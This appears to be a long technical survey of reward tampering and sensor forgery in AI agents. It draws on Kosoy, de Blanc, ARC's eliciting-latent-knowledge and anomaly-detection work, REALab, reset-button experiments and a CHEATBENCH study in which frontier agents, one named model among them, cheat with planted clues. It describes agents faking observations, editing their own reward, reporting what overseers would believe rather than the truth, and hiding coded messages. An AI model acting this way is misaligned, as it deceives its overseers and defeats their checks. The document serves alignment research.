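Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is *private*, meaning that the agent's model and beliefs do not directly affect the world. The model would not be private if, for example, the owner called the police whenever the agent's belief in the diamond dropped. For Claim 9, the designer must also make the agent plan as if its later selves will not treat changes to the model as evidence about the world. An agent of the first kind might resist retraining even when it would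 make the agent's beliefs more accurate. An agent of the second kind would not resist retraining, but it also would not protect its model from accidental damage.

Under Claim 9's conditions, belief-based rewards solve the input-tampering problem only if the reward function correctly determines from the belief state whether the agent has done the task. Otherwise, the agent can look for belief states that the function evaluates incorrectly. For example, the belief state might be a list of numbers inside a neural network, with one number tracking the diamond and another tracking what the camera will show next. The two agree on every night without tampering, so a designer who tested the reward function only on such nights could easily pick the wrong one. Taping would then earn the full reward, even though the network also contained the correct figure of 0.4. Everitt and colleagues note that the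 beliefs are interpretable in principle, because the agent has no reason to distort its own model, but finding the right number in a trained network is a separate research problem.

### Rewards that no observation could reveal

Averaging over beliefs can also hide a failure to learn. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with a good state worth 1, a bad state worth 0 and a starting state worth 0.5. The agent has two actions. In one possible world, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad one. In the other, the effects are swapped. The agent receives the same observation whatever happens, so it can never find out which world it is in.

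If both worlds are equally likely, the agent's expected reward is 0.5 at every step whatever it does, so it is doing as well as possible by its own beliefs. But an agent that knew the true world would earn 1 at every step after the first. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the first agent's expected total is 5 and the informed agent's is 9.5. Kosoy measures regret with the true reward because replacing it with the agent's expectation would remove this gap, even though expected utility would stay the same.

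*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a problem *unsolvable*, because no single policy is best for all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart. It calls a problem *hopeless* only in the extreme case where every policy is best for at least one of those functions.

Kosoy's remedy is to assign rewards to *instrumental states* instead of to the labels of hidden states. An instrumental state gives the probability of each sequence of future observations under every policy the agent might follow. Two hidden states that give the same probabilities are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. The good and bad states in the example are one instrumental state, so the good state cannot have a higher reward than the bad one.

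An *instrumental reward function* R must also be affine and continuous. "Affine" means that for any two instrumental states μ and ν and any probability p,

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p · R(μ) + (1 − p) · R(ν).

The mixture on the left makes the same predictions as a lottery that gives μ with probability p and ν otherwise, so its reward must equal the lottery's average reward. The requirement that uncertainty about the diamond stay below half a bit violates this condition, because uncertainty is zero when the diamond is certainly there or certainly gone, but a full bit for an even mixture of the two.

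"Continuous" means, roughly, that predictions about the very distant future can make only a small difference. "Always diamond" over endless nights is not continuous, because a diamond that vanishes after a billion nights is worth 0 and one that never vanishes is worth 1. The same requirement over a fixed number of nights is continuous.

### Rewards as experiments

Kosoy proves that these conditions have a practical meaning. A reward function is continuous and affine exactly when there is an experiment π, certain to end in any environment, and a bounded score r for its results such that

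R(μ) = E[r(h)],

where h is the history that the experiment produces when it starts in state μ. The score may be wrong on any one occasion, but it is right on average.

For the vault, suppose the experiment is to read a scale that correctly reports whether the diamond is there 80 per cent of the time. A score of 4/3 for "present" and −1/3 for "absent" gives the right average in both cases:

diamond there: 0.8 · 4/3 − 0.2 · 1/3 = 1

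diamond gone: 0.2 · 4/3 − 0.8 · 1/3 = 0.

If the scale were right only half the time, both cases would give the same average no matter what scores the designer chose, so the experiment could not define the reward.

The agent does not have to run the experiment all the time. Kosoy illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can pull levers to shape scrap metal with mechanical arms, and it hears sounds that hint at what is happening. Opening a shutter shows the metal clearly, but also makes the arms thrash about and ruin it. The machine can open the shutter now and then to learn which lever movements work, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time, so it usually cannot see the paperclips. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives a simpler case, in which an agent sees its reward only while a monitor is on, and receives a penalty for keeping it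 on. The agent has to switch the monitor on at first to learn where the goal is, but its best policy after that is to walk to the goal with the monitor off and earn a reward it never sees.

Kosoy also bounds how much such an agent loses while learning. The bound covers agents that see which state they are in but don't know what the state means, such as a robot that can tell gold balls from silver ones and must find out which are heavier. It requires that experiments end within a limited average time and that no mistake is permanent. Under these conditions, the agent's average loss per step goes to zero as it looks further ahead. Apart from a logarithmic factor, a horizon a thousand times longer reduces the bound to a tenth.

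#### What an experiment cannot measure

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, reach a similar condition for models that replace hidden states with predictions. A linear reward on the predictions can reproduce a reward on hidden states if and only if the hidden-state reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities that various tests succeed from each state. In one of their examples, an agent carries loads along a corridor of five cells. It sees whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying anything. The reward depends on the load, but the predictions depend only on the agent's position, so any reward based on them is the same whether or not the agent is loaded. An agent could collect such a reward near one end without carrying anything across.

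The agent in the corridor could work out whether it has a load by remembering where it has been. Kosoy allows for this with *semi-instrumental* rewards, which can depend on the history as well as the instrumental state. These are more flexible, but for any policy there is a semi-instrumental reward that makes it optimal, much as there is a history-based reward given only for following that policy.

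Kosoy's framework also has difficulty with an agent's own destruction. A bodyguard robot might need to block a bullet with its body, but if it observes nothing afterwards, its predictions are the same whether or not the person it was protecting survived. An instrumental reward must then be the same for both outcomes.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) instead has the agent assume the worst about any reward it can never observe. In the paper's example, going up leads to gold bars, going right to a snake, and going left to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts to observe the result of going left, it chooses the gold bars. The same rule would favour guarding in the vault if a covered lens counted as a hidden reward, since guarding is worth 0.9 and taping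 would count as 0. However, the method assumes that the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. A photograph makes the monitor show a false reward, which the agent would record as real.

### Experiments the agent can fake

Suppose the designer defines the reward by what someone would see on opening the vault in the morning. The photograph over the camera no longer helps the agent, but a glass copy of the diamond does. The designer could add a scratch test that exposes glass and have the experiment include it with probability p. An agent that puts in the copy whenever the diamond is missing can expect

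without guarding: 0.4 + 0.6(1 − p)

with guarding: 0.9 + 0.1(1 − p).

Any chance of a scratch test makes guarding better than not guarding. But unless p is 1, the agent still gains by using the copy on nights when guarding fails. Kosoy's theorem guarantees that the experiment measures *some* reward function without bias, but the designer has to make sure that function is the intended one, including in states the agent has prepared.

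A better experiment is possible only if some test can expose the forgery. If the agent has taped a photograph over the lens, the experiment can begin by removing it. But if the photograph is permanently glued there and no other observation depends on the diamond, every experiment gives the same result whether or not the diamond is present. A world with the diamond and a world without it are then the same instrumental state. A reward function that gives full reward when every test shows a diamond would give full reward here too. A semi-instrumental reward could penalise the act of gluing if the designer had anticipated it.

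Belief-based rewards are less vulnerable to both tricks. An agent that has left the vault unguarded and hidden the result still assigns a 0.4 probability to the diamond being there, however convincing the copy or the photograph is. But the reward function must identify what represents the diamond in the agent's model. Kosoy's rewards don't need this because they refer only to actions and observations, which stay the same when the model changes.

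### When the model no longer contains the goal

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in a model that it later replaces. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that has no clearly defined atoms, it has to work out what its goal now means. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, an ontology being the set of things that a model says exist. He rejects the option of defining goals over sensory inputs, because designers care about the world and the agent might manipulate a reward signal.

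His own method translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent searches for the translations, in both directions, that best let each model reproduce the other's transitions and sensor readings. It then values a new state at the average utility of the old states it translates into.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four cells and then learns that there are five. The best translation he found matched the new ends to the old ends and split the middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells, so the agent's goal remained the right-hand end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the new second cell would have been worth 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only when the models have finitely many states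 and the sensors stay the same, and it is too slow for large models.

The method matches sensor readings, so it can also carry over a mistake about tampering. Suppose that in the old model there are only two states, "diamond there" and "diamond gone", and the camera always shows which is true. The agent then learns about photographs, and its new model includes a state in which the diamond is gone but the camera shows "diamond". In the old model, only "diamond there" predicts that reading, so matching the readings favours translating the new state into "diamond there" and giving it full value. Separately, Kosoy sees no reason why the method's results should respect the affine condition, and therefore doubts that it produces a sound reward.

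#### The pointers problem

John Wentworth called a related difficulty the *pointers problem*. According to Abram Demski's commentary, *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth's central claim is that human values depend on *latent variables*, which people's models include to explain what they observe. An owner who wants the diamond itself, whatever the camera shows, values a latent variable. An artificial agent may have a better model than the owner's that does not contain this variable.

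Demski gives the example of depression, which people treat as a single condition but many psychologists regard as a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that modelled each of these problems in detail might have no variable for depression. It could do harm by adopting the goal of convincing people that depression has been cured, and it would perform poorly if it used the simpler human model instead. Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise this rather than use the least bad one.

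He proposes that people should judge whether the AI's estimates track the truth about what they care about, as they might trust an expert psychiatrist's diagnosis over their own. Agreement with people's own estimates is not enough, since an AI could achieve it by fooling them. In the vault, a photograph would make the owner's estimate match a false report. The owner would need other grounds for trusting the agent, such as knowing how its designers built it.

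Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* when a translation is guaranteed to exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so the two quantities are independent once its value is known. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if she can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

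The condition is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. It is sufficient because any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's variable. Temperature approximately meets the condition, since any sizeable part of a gas at equilibrium reveals the temperature of the rest. This gives some reason to expect that a goal like the one in de Blanc's physics example could carry over to a new model that still explains how the parts of the gas are related.

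The theorem tolerates small errors, but a photograph placed in front of the camera causes a large one. If an untampered camera and an untampered scale each show whether the diamond is there, the diamond's presence meets the theorem's condition exactly. With the photograph in place and the vault unguarded, the camera shows "diamond" whether or not the diamond is there. Someone who knows this has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the diamond both before and after seeing the image, so the theorem no longer guarantees a translation. To restore the guarantee, the owner would have to replace the camera with another measurement that still shows whether the diamond is there.

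## Getting a model to report what the sensors do not show

A goal based on a learned model's beliefs works only if the designer can find the part of the model that represents the diamond. The designer could train another component to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" instead of searching for that part by hand. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting honest answers this way *eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is the set of facts a model has inferred but does not output.

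*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates it. The AI's main part is a *predictor*, which takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. A search procedure then picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good. The sequence may be too complicated for a person to follow, so nobody would notice if it put a photograph of the diamond over the lens.

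The predictor has to take the photograph into account to predict the footage from such a plan correctly. Otherwise it would predict footage of the theft. Its internal calculations should therefore contain information about the tampering, even though the footage does not. The *reporter* is a component that reads those calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. If its answers were truthful, the owner could reject any plan that involved tampering, even without understanding how the tampering worked.

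### Two reporters that fit the same training data

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use nights that people understand. A weak AI runs the vault, and people watch the footage and the AI's actions, then answer questions about what happened. Some nights can include tampering that anyone would notice. Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

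| Night | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | yes | "yes" | "yes" |
| Training: a thief takes the diamond on camera | no | "no" | "no" |
| Training: a thief takes it behind a crooked photograph | no | "no" | "no" |
| Later: a thief takes it behind a perfect photograph | no | "no" | "yes" |

The two reporters give the same answers on every training night, so they have the same training error. Adding nights like the last one would not help, because people would label them "yes". Labelling mistakes even favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 nights out of 1,000, a perfect simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 990.

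The problem of identical traces in the specification recurs in the training data. Each label depends only on what a person can see and follow, so two nights that look the same to that person get the same label, and the human simulator produces exactly that label.

Unlike a specification over observations, the reporter also has access to the predictor's internal state, which may differ between two runs with the same footage. A function that separates the runs can therefore exist, but the labels also fit functions that do not separate them. Even an honest reporter can report only what the predictor has worked out, which may not include whether the diamond survived behind a photograph that nobody will ever remove.

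### What a counterexample shows

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker has to argue that the question is straightforward, that the reporter's answer is clearly wrong, and that the model had the information to answer correctly.

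In their main test case, the predictor and the people both reason with *Bayesian networks*, which are graphs of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. The people's network has a variable for where the diamond is. The predictor's might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, so the translator would have to search those points for a diamond. Real neural networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a reliable method should at least work in this simple case.

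They chose such a strict standard because a method that works on today's models could fail on more capable ones with little warning. But a counterexample doesn't show how often a method would fail in practice, and a method with a known counterexample might still work on every system anyone builds. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* claims only that the failures it describes are possible and does not estimate their probability.

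### More sensors, better labels and new experiments

The simplest proposal is to install more sensors, so that fewer kinds of tampering go unnoticed. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a more capable AI could find plans that fool the added sensors too. They also consider it dangerous for owners to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

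Labels could also come from someone who knows more than the footage shows. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the night truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses one, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong. The counterexample is a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred. It matches the operator's labels but misses an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

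AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. But the predictor learned that physics by *gradient descent*, which automatically adjusts a network to reduce its errors, and turning it into science people can follow might take far more computing than training the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the computing needed for training, so they count this as a failure.

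#### Sensors the predictor never trains on

The designer could hide a scale under the diamond, leave its readings out of the predictor's training, and show them to the people who write the labels. A simulator that considers only the camera would give wrong answers on some nights. However, as the Alignment Research Center points out, the reporter could learn to predict the scale's reading too, and answer as a person who saw both the camera footage and the scale reading would. The AI might notice the scale or infer its existence from the owner's past behaviour. This better simulator would still be wrong if a thief forged both the footage and the scale reading.

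The designer could go further and train a model to predict the reading of any sensor from a description of it. During training, people install sensors at random places and record their readings. Afterwards, the owner can use the model to predict what a thousand imaginary sensors would have shown. But every training example involves a sensor that existed. If the model can detect that a described sensor does not exist, it may treat the description as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, and its prediction could be meaningless. Even if the model works as intended, an AI that searches for sensors and tampers with them would also have tampered with the imaginary sensors if they had existed, so the correct prediction is a forged reading.

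#### Experiments after the fact

The owner could also ask a second AI to design an experiment that would expose any tampering, such as building an X-ray machine to show that the vault is empty. The experiment fails if the first AI has tampered with whatever records the result. The second AI might also tamper with the sensors itself to produce alarming evidence, which it could do whether or not anything was already wrong.

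One possible fix is to be suspicious only when a short experiment produces evidence of tampering, on the assumption that revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking that evidence from scratch. In the counterexample, tampering for 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. A simple attempt takes 200 steps and only 10 to undo, so a short experiment exposes it. But if an AI tampers for 3,100 steps, undoing it takes 300 steps, which is longer than a simple attempt from scratch, so more thorough tampering would look less suspicious.

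A related idea is to look for tampering that almost worked. If a plan puts a perfect picture in front of the camera, a slightly different plan might put up an impossible one, which people would notice. But some plans may fail completely after any small change. As an extreme case, an AI could first install a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing one action would then stop the tampering instead of making it visible.

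### Training that favours the translator

If the labels cannot separate the two reporters, the training method could favour one for other reasons. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising a reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it uses. The predictor calculates the footage last, so a reporter that relies on the footage, which people can see, would incur a larger penalty than one that uses the predictor's earlier inference that a theft occurred.

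In one counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only then tries to steal it. After the tampering, the predictor can already tell that a person will *believe* the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as the predictor is certain either that the diamond will be safe or that a person will believe it is would depend on less of the predictor than an honest reporter, so it would receive a smaller penalty.

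In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest that received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals by the counterexample that defeats them. One group uses pairs of worlds with identical sensor readings, only one of which contains the diamond. The simulator must give the same answer for both worlds, while the translator gives different answers, so these proposals reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

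A dishonest reporter can earn that reward by answering at random, using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible. In the small vault with no record of actions, a person who sees a "diamond" reading puts the probability that the diamond is there at 0.68. The reporter would answer "yes" on 68 per cent of those nights and "no" on the rest, regardless of what had happened. Its answers would vary as much as honest ones. They would be right only about 57 per cent of the time, while always answering "yes" would be right 68 per cent of the time.

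Some proposals instead reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers are less useful, but the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. If the designer allows only "yes" and "no", the reporter could still hide the code in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as questions about the far side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to proposals that required this more elaborate counterexample.

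Other proposals try to exploit further differences between the reporters:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complexity | The simulator needs a complete model of how people reason | As the predictor grows, translation can become more complex, but simulating a person does not |
| Penalise computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions | Finding them in a huge predictor may take longer than simulating a person |
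| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A translator fits only one predictor, but a simulator needs only the footage | A simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | If a screen goes up slightly faster each time, a person's answer flips once it is too fast to see | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
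| Penalise inconsistent answers across nights | A simulator considers each night separately | A simulator can also work out which set of answers people would find consistent |

Some of these counterexamples are weaker than others. Christiano and colleagues thought some set of training questions might make simulation slow enough for a penalty on computing time to work, and they called their argument against consistency checks far from watertight.

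### Checking the reason for a prediction

By late 2022, ARC had moved to *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which does not start from a reporter. The method is to find the usual reason the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond, then check whether the same reason applies to a new plan. On ordinary nights, the reason might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames, the footage looks equally steady only because the thief matched the copy to the original. The method would flag the plan because the usual explanation no longer accounts for the prediction.

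The training nights may include some undetected tampering, so ARC proposes a cautious test. The designer picks an ε larger than the share of successful-looking nights that could be due to tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the successful-looking nights is "plausibly good". A new prediction passes only if every plausibly good set explains it.

Suppose the diamond appears safe for these reasons, and ε is 0.5 per cent:

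| Reason | Share of successful-looking nights |
|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 90 per cent |
| The lock held | 9.7 per cent |
| A dog scared the thief away | 0.2 per cent |
| Someone tampered with the camera | 0.1 per cent |

The first two reasons together account for 99.7 per cent, so they form a plausibly good set. The test flags a night with a photograph because this set does not explain it. The test passes a night when the lock held, because no set can reach 99.5 per cent without the lock. It also flags the dog, which is too rare to distinguish from tampering. Lowering ε to 0.15 per cent would fix this, but the designer would have to be confident that tampering was rarer than that.

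#### New ways of succeeding

ARC regards false alarms about new defences as a more serious problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, the camera usually showed it in place because there was no thief. A clever new defence against a real thief would then count as abnormal, just like a photograph held in front of the camera. ARC first replies that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do better than people. Where people only need a warning, they could also review each unusual case themselves.

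Its main reply is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and examine why they agree. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or a new defence stops the thief, both sensors show success because the diamond is there. If a thief forges both readings, they agree for a different reason.

To test this, the method searches for an explanation that accounts for as little as possible of the sensors' agreement on the new night. The explanation must still account for nearly all the agreement in training, and it must explain each of the two new readings separately. To account for the agreement in training, it has to include the diamond as a common cause. If the plan uses a new defence, explaining the new readings also requires the link from the defence to the diamond, and that link explains why the sensors agree. If the readings are forged, the explanation can link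 the thief to each reading separately and omit the fact that the two forgeries occur together. This leaves the agreement unexplained, so the method flags the plan.

ARC considered this plausible for simple kinds of explanation but had not worked out the details. It also lacked an adequate definition of "explanation". It does not expect to prove that a large network predicts steady images because diamonds persist, so it wants a weaker standard than proof that still shows how the network's weights produce the prediction.

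ARC did not think that models at the time posed hard cases of eliciting latent knowledge. In small test worlds, it saw little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn than the translator. Ordinary training would probably work there, so a method's success would be weak evidence that it works in the worst case. Anomaly detection was already difficult enough in existing models to be worth studying, and Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found no detector that worked across all the models and tasks they tried.

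### The programme in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on the earlier step of explaining what networks do. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time.

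Knowing the structure behind a rare event can make its probability much easier to estimate. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million runs in total. ARC reported methods that compete with random testing for networks with random weights, and partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Both kinds of network are much simpler than a model that could predict a vault's footage.

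*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan that is mostly on hold. It reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it, although many at ARC remain optimistic.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and explained why in *returning to arc*. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has an explanation, but more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. He still expects good explanations would let designers define a goal by what *causes* the sensor readings, such as a diamond being in the vault. ARC has spent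 little time on this recently because it does not yet know how to find the explanations.

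## Experiments with agents that can tamper

In most experiments on tampering, the agent can either do a task or alter the signal that it was done, and the experimenter can see what really happened. For example, a researcher can let an agent in a simulated vault choose between guarding the diamond and taping up a photograph, then look behind the photograph and count how often the diamond is gone.

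### A reward that the agent can pick up

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of 3D rooms built at DeepMind to study tampering. An ordinary simulator passes the reward straight to the agent. In REALab, a program writes the reward into the room as the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads it from there. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks.

Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the program represents a reward of 1 by putting the other block at position 1. If the agent moves the other block to position 50, it reads a reward of 50 until the program puts the block back at the next step. If the agent moves the base block to −50 instead, the program doesn't move it back, and the agent reads every later reward as 50 higher than it is.

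Moving these blocks changes the reward after the program has computed it, so it is neither input tampering nor a change to the program. REALab allows input tampering too, because the program computes the reward from the agent's score, which can also be stored in blocks.

Uesato and colleagues used these rooms to test decoupled approval, in which a supervisor rates an action drawn separately from the one the agent carries out. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a door that opened only when the agent stood on a sensor was worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the reward the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the reward the program wrote.

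| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward, without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

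The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in order, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline like this one. By that standard, the policy-gradient version of decoupled approval shows no sign of tampering for gain.

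Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from using approval. An approval agent maximises only its next rating, so it has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. It tampered when its route to the apples passed them. Decoupling then roughly halved the tampering rate for Q-learning and cut it by two thirds for policy gradients. The approval ratings came from a network trained on the true reward, and a real supervisor would not have access to that reward.

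The tampering count would miss an agent that moved the blocks holding its score. The program would compute a false reward but record it correctly, so the two numbers would agree. The average true reward would still reveal the tampering, because the simulator counts the apples itself.

Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test". If a method fails there, nobody should trust it in the real world, but a pass proves much less because the real world offers many more ways to tamper. In some experiments they had to move the blocks closer to the apples, because the agents otherwise never discovered that they could tamper. The 78 per cent therefore applies to agents with an easy way to tamper nearby, and does not show how often an agent would find one unaided.

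### Language models and later experiments

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues found that language models trained in environments that rewarded simple gaming, such as flattery, could generalise to editing their own reward. These models tampered with the reward function rather than with its inputs.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reviews several later experiments. David Africa and Hans Ting observed grade inflation when a model's grades for its own work determined its reward. Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao found that reinforcement learning locked language-model agents into locally rewarding strategies before they discovered safer ones. The experiment closest to the photograph in the vault used a cleaning gridworld where an agent can hide dirt under a rug. A learning agent there earned nearly the maximum reward from the dirt sensor and never achieved the true objective.

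Most of this work tests whether an agent finds a way to exploit the signal when doing so is the best strategy under the reward it receives, as in the theory of incentives. In two studies from November 2026, Metoyer examines a case where abandoning the task is suboptimal even under the agent's own reward.

### A button that relieves a need

In Metoyer's main task, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has artificial needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The sum of the squared needs is the agent's *drive*, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent gains reward when the drive falls and loses reward when it rises, so it can earn at most 0.75 per episode this way.

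The agent can tamper by pressing a button that sets all three needs to zero. Metoyer classes this as input tampering because it changes the values used to compute the reward. It is a weaker forgery than the photograph, since the agent can't fake the separate reward for reaching the goal. An agent that never reaches the goal earns at most 0.75 in total, while one that presses the button once or twice and also reaches the goal can earn at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked.

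The agents with the button nevertheless usually failed. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, solved the main task in 2 of 80 training runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the counts were 0 of 20 with the button and 20 of 20 without it. In the main task, agents with the button picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. They collected 0.71 to 0.74 of the possible 0.75 from relieving their needs.

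It is tempting to conclude that they gave up the task to press the button. All 80 runs averaged more than five presses per episode, but an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press on 14.3 per cent of steps, or about 91 times in a full episode of 640. The table shows how often the trained agents pressed, and how often they chose the same action when it did nothing:

| Growth of each need per step | Training signal rescaled? | Presses, working button | Presses, dead button |
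|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | yes | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/160 | no | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/40 | yes | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/40 | no | 18.9% | 1.9% |

When the needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the button less often than they would have by chance. They also chose actions close to randomly overall, so the number of presses per episode mostly reflects how long the episodes lasted. These results weaken the claim that the agents sought the button, at least by the end of training.

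But a low rate does not show that the agents ignored it. In three of the four settings, they pressed a working button far more often than a dead one. When the training signal was rescaled, the rate early in training was also well above chance, at 25 per cent for slow growth and 71 per cent for fast growth. The agents also have little to relieve soon after a press. At the slower growth rate, each need is only 0.1 after 16 steps, which makes the drive 0.03. Metoyer reports that PPO failed to learn the task and its choices stayed scattered, but that it adjusted how often it pressed to how fast the needs grew.

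Metoyer suggests that frequent small rewards for relief drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not test this. The agents reached the goal at least once in 79 of 80 runs, typically within the first 30,000 of two million steps, but few learned to return. Metoyer used only one set of PPO settings apart from the rescaling, and an algorithm that explores differently might do better.

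Penalizing the agent for each press solved the problem. With slow growth and rescaling, the agents solved the task in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted only 3 of 20 at 0.1. This remedy requires the designer to detect every press, just as a vault owner would have to detect every photograph to penalize the agent for using one.

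### A reward chosen by search

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, asked whether a reward selected for helping agents learn would also resist tampering. Two search methods tried 240 combinations of needs, using 1,560 training runs in which no agent had a reset button. Metoyer then took the reward chosen by an evolutionary search and trained new agents with it, with and without the button:

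| | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean learning score (average success rate over training) | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Presses in the last tenth of training | 0.004% of steps | 7.9% of steps |

Agents trained on the task reward alone scored 0.286, so the extra reward, which had been helpful, became worse than none once agents could reset it, although this comparison used different random seeds. The press rate was again below the 14.3 per cent expected by chance, but far above the rate for a dead button. Metoyer had planned to use more than one press per episode as one criterion for calling the behaviour "wireheading-like", but acknowledges that a random agent would also meet it. The evidence from the collapse in learning that the button did harm is much stronger than the evidence from the press count that agents sought to press it.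 The search did not protect against the exploit because none of its training runs contained it.

### Cheating by frontier agents

Agents built on large language models have many more ways to get a good result without doing the work. In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them in September 2026 on ten kinds of task. In the agentic tasks, the prompt makes clear that the user expects honest work, but the agent has some way to cheat, usually by using a planted clue. An agent that finds the clue is counted as cheating only if it acts on the clue.

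Overall rates ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. In one protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs but opened the file in its next command.

Few of the acts that Phan and colleagues describe resemble a photograph over a camera:

| Category | Main act counted as cheating | Does tampering with the assessment also count? |
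|---|---|---|
| Mathematical research | reading a planted proof | no |
| Visual tasks | reading a planted answer | yes |
| Creative writing | reading another candidate's story | yes |
| Drawing competition | reading the hidden marking scheme | yes |
| Menial computation | reading the answers or using forbidden code | yes |
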